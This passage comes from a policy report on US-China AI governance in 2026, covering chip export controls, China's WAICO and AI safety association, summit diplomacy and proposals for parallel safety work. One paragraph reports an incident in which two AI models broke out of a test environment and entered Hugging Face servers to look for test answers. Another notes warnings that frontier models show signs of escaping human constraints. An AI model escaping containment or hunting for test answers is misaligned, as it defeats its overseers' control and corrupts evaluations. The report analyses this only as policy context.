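China's diplomatic habits are also older than the controls. Xi launched the Belt and Road Initiative in 2013, and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a Chinese-led lender based in Beijing, opened in 2016. So Beijing was courting developing countries and founding international organisations years before anyone in Washington proposed restricting AI chips. It had also long preferred the United Nations, where developing countries have most of the votes.

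In 2023 China supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI. Less than two years later it proposed its own institution, WAICO, which is outside the UN system. In between, the United States tightened its chip controls several times. The argument about rival institutions predicts this kind of move out of a shared body.

The timing fits other explanations just as well. Washington allowed H20 sales again in the same month that China proposed WAICO, so the proposal did not follow a new restriction. The Trump administration's rejection of global AI rules also gave China a chance to lead.

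Beijing's own stated reason is that the UN is too weak. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, Qing Yuan (2026) complains that "multiple complex factors" keep the UN from coordinating AI governance and that too many separate bodies are at work. The essay does not mention that WAICO increases the number of these bodies.

The controls probably influenced what China says to possible members more than its decision to seek them. A government that wants AI chips and fears the United States will block sales has reason to listen when China attacks technology barriers. The Diffusion Rule supported China's argument for a few months because it would have limited sales to many countries that had no part in the rivalry between Washington and Beijing.

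#### The safety association

The China AI Safety and Development Association is the Chinese body closest to what American and British labs mean by AI safety, and its history is the best documented. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), reconstructs that history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. In its account, chip controls played no part in the decision to found the association.

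The push for a Chinese AI safety institute began with a small group of Chinese scientists who, in the late 2010s, worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Some of them took part in international meetings, including the Bletchley summit of November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for AI safety. Several influential people then wanted a Chinese counterpart. They included Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

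The idea of a national AI safety institute gained support at a Beijing conference in June 2024, after the American physicist Max Tegmark raised it on a panel. The next month, the Party's Central Committee made a system for supervising AI safety one of its official goals. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become the national institute, and some put up websites that presented them as the institute. The winning design linked existing institutions in a network, which avoided choosing between the rivals. The network debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

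Singer and colleagues think the scientists were genuinely concerned, but that the government backed them mainly to get a place in international discussions. The association's structure supports this view. It doesn't test models itself. When Singer and colleagues wrote, it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had more than 100 employees and £50 million a year. The association's website was only in English, and its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

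This history resembles the explanation of China's nuclear diplomacy that stresses contact with foreign experts, which blacklists threaten more than chip controls do.

One of the association's members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. Singer and colleagues warn that the listing could make contact harder. Singapore has nonetheless worked with the academy on attacking AI models to find their weaknesses.

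China also stayed outside the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The United States and its partners had announced their plan for the network in May 2024, so some Chinese experts may have wanted a Chinese institute partly in the hope of joining. If so, exclusion led China to build an institution that would help it cooperate. But excluding China from the network and denying it chips are separate policies, and Washington could change either without the other.

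### Substitutes for cooperation, or further channels

The new bodies could replace cooperation with the United States or provide more ways to pursue it. SESEC leans towards the first view, describing WAICO as the product of years of Chinese effort to shape "an alternative governance architecture" and noting that most members have limited technology. Apart from China, none of the members named by Xinhua and Caixin Global has a leading frontier lab. They can learn from China about testing dangerous models but have little to teach it, and any limit they accepted would not restrain the labs China worries about.

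WAICO could also make it easier for China to refuse American requests, because China can earn a reputation for being responsible about AI among 37 friendly countries by offering training, without letting anyone inspect its data centres.

Chinese officials call the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) a "useful supplement" to the UN, which they say should remain the main channel, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave this view some support. He attended the signing and, as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports, called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. In its action plan, China also backs two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue.

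The safety association fits this description better than WAICO does, because its main job is to talk to foreign safety institutes. At its launch, it proposed that scientists and governments agree on red lines and set warning thresholds for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. This proposal belongs on the same level of the ladder of cooperation as incident alerts and the exchange of testing methods.

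The association also wanted the world to stay informed about "the potentially most advanced AI systems" and to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. The most advanced systems are American, so this would give China a view into American labs. Of all these texts, this one comes closest to what McGuire's theory predicts, which is that a China that is behind will ask for a check on the leader. But the association's link to the government is unclear, and its request did not include slowing anyone down.

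The order of events in 2026 suggests that China is not using WAICO purely as a substitute for talks with the United States. China agreed to AI talks with Washington in May, founded WAICO in July and accepted a US-China channel for incident alerts in September. There is no record so far of China refusing to discuss a danger with Washington on the grounds that WAICO was already handling it, which would be a clear sign of substitution. WAICO seems to compete for influence over developing countries, and China can pursue that while talking to Washington about loss of control over AI.

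### Concern about AI risk at home

Chinese officials' concern about AI safety grew after 2022, when it should have faded or at least stopped growing if denial had weakened China's interest in safety. A Chinese ministry had already published ethical norms in 2021 that asked for AI to stay under human control, but Singer and colleagues find that regulators at the time cared most about keeping politically sensitive content off the internet. China's 2023 rules for chatbots had much the same focus.

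Increasingly senior officials then warned about the technology itself. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the American research institute MIRI, quotes several of these warnings. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the UN compared AI to "a runaway wild horse" and wanted people to be able to press a stop button. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries". In July 2026 Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". MIRI fears extinction from superhuman AI, so it had reason to pick the most encouraging quotations, and most of them come from speeches to foreign audiences. Domestic documents are better evidence because their writers have less to gain from pleasing foreigners.

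In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to look for material about the test. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary on Qiushi's website, was a response to the incident. It compares the models to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room to search the teacher's desk for the answers. It explains why a capable system with a harmless goal can still do harm, and says that more and more people see loss of control as a real danger. It blames the incident on America's market-led approach, so its warning is also an argument for China's model of governance.

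On 14 September, the authorities released AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, the third version in two years. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), it updates the official classification of AI risks and recommends technical and regulatory countermeasures. The framework burdens Chinese companies less than a law would, but the repeated revisions suggest that officials are still interested in AI safety.

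#### The state security minister's six risks

A day earlier the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had published an essay in the magazine of China's internet regulator. He lists six risks, which the financial news site JRJ (2026) summarises in Chinese:

1. Hostile forces use AI to spread political rumours and stir up conflict.
2. AI makes cyberattacks easier and cheaper.
3. Foreign spies use it to collect data, and careless Chinese users leak more.
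4. Some countries use entity lists and technology controls to keep others from advancing.
5. Biased or opaque algorithms disrupt society faster than the law can respond.
6. AI changes warfare.

Chen's six risks do not include an AI system escaping human control. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Chen writes mostly about security, particularly the Party's own. An official with these worries does not necessarily want to cooperate with Americans, since four of the six risks involve foreign enemies or rivals.

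Two of the risks bear directly on technology denial. The fourth is technology denial itself. Chen considers the chip controls one of the dangers of AI, so it is hard to imagine Beijing agreeing to keep them out of a discussion of AI safety, as McGuire would like.

In the second, Chen names two American systems, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in cyberattacks and a serious danger to China's critical infrastructure. McGuire expects this kind of fear to make China welcome talks that restrain the United States, but Chen's remedies are almost all domestic. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wants stronger security reviews, a national platform to monitor AI risks, new laws and more research on chips and basic software. Internationally, he asks for fair and open rules and opposes "hegemonism and technological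 barriers", but he does not ask for any limit on American models.

Fear of the leading country's AI has led at least one powerful official to call for self-reliance. But a security minister writing for Chinese officials is less likely than some other officials to propose arms control, and Chinese diplomats were preparing for an AI summit at the time.

#### The Qiushi essay

Qing Yuan's essay of 16 November describes the danger more starkly than Chen does. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI could develop goals people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. The warning's appearance in Qiushi is notable because the leadership uses articles there to tell Party members what it wants them to think about.

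The same essay gives the official version of the argument that denial damages cooperation. Qing Yuan accuses "individual countries" of repeatedly imposing unilateral export controls, and claims that this keeps eroding trust between the great powers and has stalled work on controlling military AI, sharing open-source models and assessing risks together. Joint risk assessment is close to the exchange of testing methods, so on this account the controls block cooperation in the middle of the ladder.

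Beijing has an obvious interest in saying so, because it wants the controls removed. The essay's proposals are more informative. Qing Yuan would rebuild trust by starting with subjects that are not sensitive, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, before taking on harder ones. Cooperation on those first subjects would not reduce the danger the essay describes. Qing Yuan also defends each country's right to choose its own form of regulation and opposes a single model for all. Verified limits need common rules and foreign inspectors, so a government that sincerely holds this position would find them hard to accept even if Washington let it buy every chip it wanted.

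On 27 November Qiushi's website republished the part of the essay that warns of losing control, without the passage on export controls. The editors may have left that passage out only for length, but the selection suggests that they thought the warning worth reading on its own.

Beijing kept caring about AI safety after the export controls, but the record doesn't show that the controls increased its concern. AI also became far more capable between 2022 and 2026, and American models caused most of the incidents that Chinese officials cite. Concern might have grown even faster if Chinese labs had been able to buy the chips to build equally dangerous models.

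### Why Beijing would not slow down

Chinese officials' concern about AI did not lead them to support a global slowdown. Dario Amodei called for one on 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with him, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry first responded two days later with its remark about fearmongering. Asked again the next day, spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the speed of AI made it more important to strengthen safeguards, and that no single country or company could find the solution alone.

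*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) treats this as a dismissal. Guo never explicitly said that China would not slow down, but he did not offer to, and he called on everyone to promote AI's "open and inclusive development".

Part of the reason may be that Amodei paired the proposal with continued chip restrictions and a warning that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. Beijing was unlikely to welcome a slowdown on those terms.

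But the refusal predates his essay. In July Zhong Yan wrote that the answer to the risk of losing control was to speed up governance while developing AI, and certainly not to refuse to develop it. The government also has large economic plans for AI. In *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Cowhig (2026), who translated the opening of Chen's essay, describes AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through industry, science, health care, education and government. By Chen's count, more than 500 million people in China were already using AI products in June 2026. These plans would give the government reason to reject a slowdown even if it could buy any chip it wanted.

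The heads of three American labs had said they favoured slowing down, and China responded by complaining about fearmongering. This fits poorly with the bargaining argument, because a country that is behind and wants limits on the leader should at least have asked what the labs were prepared to give up. McGuire could answer that China is not yet far enough behind to want limits. Also, no government had made an offer, and the day before Beijing replied, President Trump had played down the idea of a slowdown.

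A better test would be for the US government itself to propose a slowdown with no chip restrictions attached. If China accepted, or asked about inspections, the chip restrictions would look like the main obstacle. If it answered again that countries should govern AI while developing it, the obstacle would be China's own plans for growth.

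## The 2026 summits: AI talks resumed while controls tightened

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power abroad. Three days later Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen and said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. China kept talking about AI safety despite the new rule, which is some evidence that restrictions don't make it less willing to cooperate. But the United States seems to have asked for very little in Shenzhen, and the AI talks the two governments had planned for November may not have taken place.

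| Date in 2026 | AI safety between the two countries | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | The governments agree to a dialogue on AI after the Beijing summit | – |
| 31 May | – | BIS confirms that its licence requirement covers Chinese-owned firms abroad |
| About 20 September | First session of the dialogue, during trade talks | – |
| 23–25 September | Washington summit: agreement on a channel for AI incidents and another session in November | – |
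| 16 November | – | BIS releases the remote-access rule |
| 17 November | – | China condemns the rule and promises "necessary measures" |
| 19 November | Shenzhen meeting; the American side reports an agreement on military AI | The rule takes effect |

### From Beijing to Washington

The agreement in May said little about what the dialogue would cover. Jay Kimmel, the former diplomat who compared AI to China's nuclear build-up, wrote shortly before the September summit that few details were available. The first session took place around 20 September, while officials from both countries were meeting in the United States for their eighth round of trade consultations. A spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry says in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the session was part of the trade consultation mechanism.

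This arrangement brings AI safety close to the chip dispute. Kimmel wants the two governments to confine discussion of export controls to their economic channels, so that the issue doesn't take over the safety talks as it did in Geneva in 2024. Instead, the governments put the safety talks inside an economic channel. The same officials could easily offer progress on one subject for concessions on another, or delay one because of a disagreement over the other.

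Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the leaders also extended their trade truce by two months, kept working on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The AI channel was thus one of several ways the two countries were trying to calm their relationship.

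The channel is still the highest level of cooperation on AI that China has reached with the United States. How much it requires depends on details that the governments had not settled in September. Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to state television, discussed those details in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from early October. The account had warned that safety talks could become a tool of containment, but it was more optimistic about cooperation than a few months earlier. It reported that Chinese negotiators had run short of time and left the specifics for November.

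Yuyuan Tantian wanted the November session to begin by defining "major risk" and "serious loss of control", because the two governments could not coordinate without shared definitions. It then wanted them to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a government that fails to report, which would make reporting an obligation rather than a courtesy. This is a commentator's proposal, but the account is close to the Chinese state, and the proposal asks for more than either government has publicly offered.

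Governments can also leave an existing channel unused. In 2023, after a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States, the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a line the two countries had built for such moments. As Kimmel recalls, the Chinese military did not connect the call. If an AI system from one country attacked networks in the other, the first country's government might stay silent for the same reasons, which would have little to do with chips.

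The channel was not yet working in November. Sputnik's Chinese service reported on 11 November that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries were setting up direct lines to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He also said that, on Trump's instructions, the US side had begun work on a new round of the AI dialogue.

### The remote-access rule

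Five days later BIS released its rule on rented computing power. News reports differ on some of the terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule itself, sets these:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS will decide each application on its merits.
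- Exporters also need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if the required reports are made.
- Data centres that already supply Chinese companies on this scale must obtain a licence within 90 days, which is by 17 February 2027, or face export restrictions.
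- Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt from the limit on rented computing power.

Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12 million points in total on the scale that US export rules use to rate chips. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s across data centres that operate as a single system. A company could run a useful service on that many chips but could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

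By its own terms, the rule took effect when the government published it in the Federal Register on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, instead reported for the Associated Press that it took effect immediately on 16 November.

#### Why it came that week

The timing of the rule was largely due to a scandal in the United States. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed. That Singapore-based company rents computing power to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Dille (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the affair in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. BIS used an emergency-style procedure that let it impose the rule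 before asking for comments, as Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

Pressure for the rule had been building for some time, as the House of Representatives had already passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. But nothing China did on AI safety that autumn seems to have prompted the rule, and relations were improving when it came out. Trump said that day that relations with China were very good.

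He also suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back earlier restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, Tang reports. If so, at least one senior official shared the fear that new controls would damage relations, and that fear had softened American policy.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the AI talks with China. The department responsible for persuading Beijing to cooperate on AI safety therefore helped write the largest new restriction of the year, and apparently considers the two efforts compatible.

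#### Beijing's answer

China responded on 17 November. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun also accused Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning applying American law to trade between other countries. He said the restrictions went against the two sides' common understandings and that China would take the necessary steps to protect its interests.

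The complaint about common understandings implies that Beijing thought the year's summits had committed Washington to some restraint on technology, although neither government had announced such a promise. If Chinese officials really believed this, they would have learned from the rule that an understanding with Trump does not protect them from his own departments. That lesson would do more harm to a future agreement on limits than to a hotline.

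Guo did not name a specific measure. Neither the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's remarks after it mentions a countermeasure, so the threat seems to have had no visible effect on the summit. In December 2024, by contrast, China banned mineral exports within a day. Beijing may have been waiting this time, since the existing rental contracts have until February and a threat it has not carried out is still useful in trade negotiations.

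### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

After returning to Washington, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne reported that he ranked this among the main achievements of Trump's trip.

China's account of the same meeting contains no such agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's version, but it is Xi's recommendation about AI in general and does not mention weapons or the armed forces. The only joint decision in the Chinese account is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

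The safest conclusion is that both governments favour human control of AI, but only the American side reports a more specific understanding about its military use. In Lima in 2024, both governments published the same sentence about human control of nuclear weapons. The understanding on military AI is easier for China to disregard because it appears only in the American account.

Bessent's wording is loose too. He first spoke of "any military decisions", which would cover even aiming a single anti-missile gun, and then of "major military actions", which might exclude almost everything short of a war. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Neither has described a way to verify it. If the agreement holds, it goes further than the Lima statement because it would also apply to conventional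 weapons.

The two governments had already disagreed about what to call the technology. After the September summit, the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed on "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump uses that phrase but Xi says "artificial intelligence" throughout. The difference is harmless in itself, but it is a reason to be cautious about agreements that only one government has described.

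The Chinese account also contains no complaint from Xi about American technology restrictions, though his government may have chosen not to publish one. He had complained about them to Biden at both Woodside and Lima. The Shenzhen meeting came two days after his Foreign Ministry condemned the new rule, yet in the published text he asks only that the two sides address each other's concerns on trade. He warned Trump about Taiwan much more plainly. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disagreements over AI chips and export controls remained, so Beijing still cared about them, but it seems to have kept them from spoiling the meeting.

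Trump was less cooperative than Xi on AI rules. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An ambitious agreement would therefore have failed there even without the controls.

### How much the week can show

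This episode is the closest to a direct test of whether technology denial sets back cooperation. For once, poor relations were not the reason Washington tightened the controls. A corporate scandal largely decided the timing, and the leaders had arranged their meeting in September. The rule was also serious, because it closed a route that Chinese companies depended on for frontier training.

The week was also a hard test because Washington chose almost exactly the timing Xiao had warned against. If bad timing were as harmful as Xiao fears, Xi should at least have been cooler about AI than in September, but his public position was the same.

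Supporters of the controls can fairly cite this result. It also fits their claim that the damage to trust is already done, so one more restriction changes little. But the bargaining argument's prediction also failed. China responded to the tighter controls by protesting and then repeating its earlier statements. It did not propose limits on the leader or offer a safety commitment in return for relief.

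The result is limited evidence because three days is very little time for a government to change its policy, and the rule had not yet hurt any Chinese company much. Companies with rental contracts had another three months, and BIS might still grant their suppliers licences. Resentment could grow in February, when data centre operators in Southeast Asia start turning Chinese customers away.

Xi's statement in Shenzhen was also easy to make, since Chinese officials had been calling for human control of AI for years. To find out whether the rule made China less willing to do something difficult, the United States would have had to request it, for example by asking for access to a Chinese lab's safety tests.

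Xi had other reasons to keep the meeting friendly. He was hosting the region's leaders, and on the same day he brought Trump and Putin together to talk about nuclear weapons. AsiaOne reported that the trade truce would probably depend on another meeting between Xi and Trump, in Miami in mid-December. A quarrel over rented chips could have ended the truce and the tariff cuts. Cooperation on AI may have survived simply because it was tied to issues that mattered more to Beijing.

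Both governments had also come to fear what new models could do to their computer networks. In September, China's minister of state security had named two American models as a danger. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American labs needed to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. These fears gave both governments a reason to keep talking whatever BIS did. The controls could have reduced China's interest in talks while the hacking increased it, with no change visible to an outsider.

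#### The missing November session

The AI talks planned for November would have been a better test than the presidents' meeting, because officials were supposed to use them to settle awkward details. It isn't clear whether the talks took place. Bessent's remark of 11 November could mean that the new round had begun or only that his staff were preparing it. On 24 November, a caption to a column by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still described the next session as set for that month. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the session took place.

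If China postponed the session because of the rule, the friendly meeting in Shenzhen gives the wrong impression. Beijing would have protected the summit, which it wanted for many reasons, and let the AI talks suffer. This would resemble what happened under Biden, when China agreed to a second round of talks that never took place. But the presidents' trip and the trade negotiations occupied many of the same officials, which could explain a delay equally well. The officials may also have met quietly. China has not publicly said that it postponed anything because of the controls, although it openly gave its reason in the nuclear case of 2024.

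It is also possible that Xi would have offered more without the rule. For instance, the two presidents might have opened the incident channel in Shenzhen or announced a list of events that each would report. There is no way to know, and the lack of a visible setback doesn't rule out such a loss.

### What veterans of past dialogues think is feasible

For an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, Kimmel polled 13 people to find out which subjects the two countries could keep discussing despite the tension between them. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in unofficial meetings of experts, known as Track II.

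Everyone rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that an official dialogue would make real progress on the topic, given all the ways such dialogues fail. Value meant how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

| | Former officials | Unofficial-dialogue and AI safety experts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 7 | 6 |
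| Value of cooperation | Broadly agreed that it was valuable | Saw the topics as more urgent |
| Feasibility | Above 50% for only two topics | More optimistic on nearly every topic |

Besides nuclear risk, the former officials discussed using new AI models to find and repair flaws in open-source software, the freely shared code that both countries' networks run on. The idea is attractive because each repair protects everyone, but Kimmel warns that it would need close cooperation. If one country reports a flaw to the other, the other could exploit it before anyone fixes it.

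When Kimmel combined the two ratings, four subjects scored highest: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons; biosecurity controls on models; dangers from terrorists and other groups outside government; and nuclear risk. In the first three, the two governments share an enemy and neither has to slow its own labs. Kimmel would begin with inexpensive exchanges of information and build up to technical cooperation.

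Kimmel recruited the poll's participants through his own contacts and their referrals, and with only seven people, one changed rating can noticeably move an average. Only the first group had taken part in government talks with Chinese officials, so their pessimism probably deserves more weight. But that group may be judging 2026 by failures that had other causes, while the second group meets Chinese scientists who already take the subject seriously.

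Kimmel also did not ask whether the chip controls had made the topics less feasible, but his examples of failure offer some indirect evidence. China suspended several dialogues after then House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and pulled back after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade and after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese jet. Political or military shocks, not technology restrictions, caused all of these breakdowns. Kimmel also mentions grievances as a way for talks to fail, which is closer to what chip controls did in Geneva. His evidence suggests that controls are more likely to make a meeting unproductive than to get it cancelled.

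He also recalls a 2015 agreement in which both governments promised not to steal business secrets by hacking to help their own companies. By his account, it was short-lived, and it was unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge the purpose of an intrusion. The reported agreement on military AI has a similar weakness, since only the Chinese armed forces can know how much thought a Chinese officer gave a machine's recommendation before approving it.

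### Safety in parallel

If neither pressure nor relief has won much from Beijing, the two governments could stop tying safety to chips. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, proposes this in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) and calls it "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the dangers of its own systems because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. The important decisions would be domestic, and a binding agreement would be a bonus.

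Talks could still make each side better at safety, mainly by letting them share ways to test whether a model can design a new pathogen or deliberately escape its operators' control. They could also show each side what the other is doing. Without that knowledge, Sheehan argues, leaders in both capitals will assume that the other side is ignoring safety in a reckless race.

This would have the two countries exchange testing methods, one of the higher rungs on the ladder. Such methods can also help a rival build stronger models, so Sheehan's rule is to share what improves safety much more than capability. For example, he would accept giving a rival a technique that made its models 25% safer and 2% more capable. Where the details are too sensitive, officials could discuss their general approach to testing. He also thinks the United States could learn from China, which has four years of experience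 making companies register and test their models.

He doesn't expect either side to believe the other's promises. A Chinese official who says Beijing takes a risk seriously may be lying, but a few hours of detailed conversation will usually reveal whether anyone in Beijing has worked on it. American negotiators would be more confident about what the Chinese understand, and could judge what China is likely to do from its interests.

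Sheehan insists that the United States should not loosen chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety promises. Making an AI system safe is continuous work on a changing problem, and a government that does it only as a concession will do it badly. China's missile promises of the 1990s support his view, because China kept finding gaps in commitments it had accepted mainly for the reward. If Chinese officials want only to bargain over chips, he thinks the Americans should walk away.

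Sheehan thus agrees with Chris McGuire that chips should stay off the agenda. But he would start useful exchanges now, while McGuire thinks maximum pressure must come before any serious agreement. So far, events support Sheehan's view on modest steps. China accepted the incident channel when it was only months behind the United States, and both countries could justify every AI agreement of 2026 on their own. Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in these terms, saying it had nothing to do with competition.

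China may not accept the separation of safety talks from technology controls, however. Its minister of state security lists such controls among the risks of AI, and Guo, in protesting the remote-access rule, treated it as a breach of what the two sides had agreed. A Chinese delegation could come to a meeting about dangerous models and talk about chips, as happened in 2024. Following Sheehan's advice to walk away would then end the exchange, and the controls would have prevented cooperation.

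A deeper objection is that parallel safety would leave the race in place. Each government would test its models more carefully while still building stronger ones as fast as it could, and a lab that feared losing would still be tempted to cut a test short. Sheehan hopes that seeing the other side's precautions will ease some of this pressure. It might, since people in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment were more reckless after their opponents had been reckless. But by the same logic, seeing that a rival was careless would encourage more recklessness.

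Successful safety work could even make a mutual limit harder to reach, because it makes racing more attractive. In the invented example used earlier to illustrate the bargain over limits, accidents from racing lower each country's payoff by 20, and both countries prefer a limit whenever China's chance of winning is between about 0.36 and 0.64. If parallel safety work halved that loss to 10, racing would be worth 40 to the two countries together instead of 20, so both would gain from the work. A limit would still be worth 60, but both would want it only if China's chance of winning were between about 0.43 and 0.57.

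This outcome is good if the safety work removes most of the danger, but bad if the tests catch common accidents and miss a rare catastrophe, because the governments would then feel safe enough to keep racing towards it. Sheehan answers that binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now, so parallel safety work does not take the place of a stronger deal the two countries could have had. He admits that this work might not be enough, and that both countries would then have to adapt quickly.
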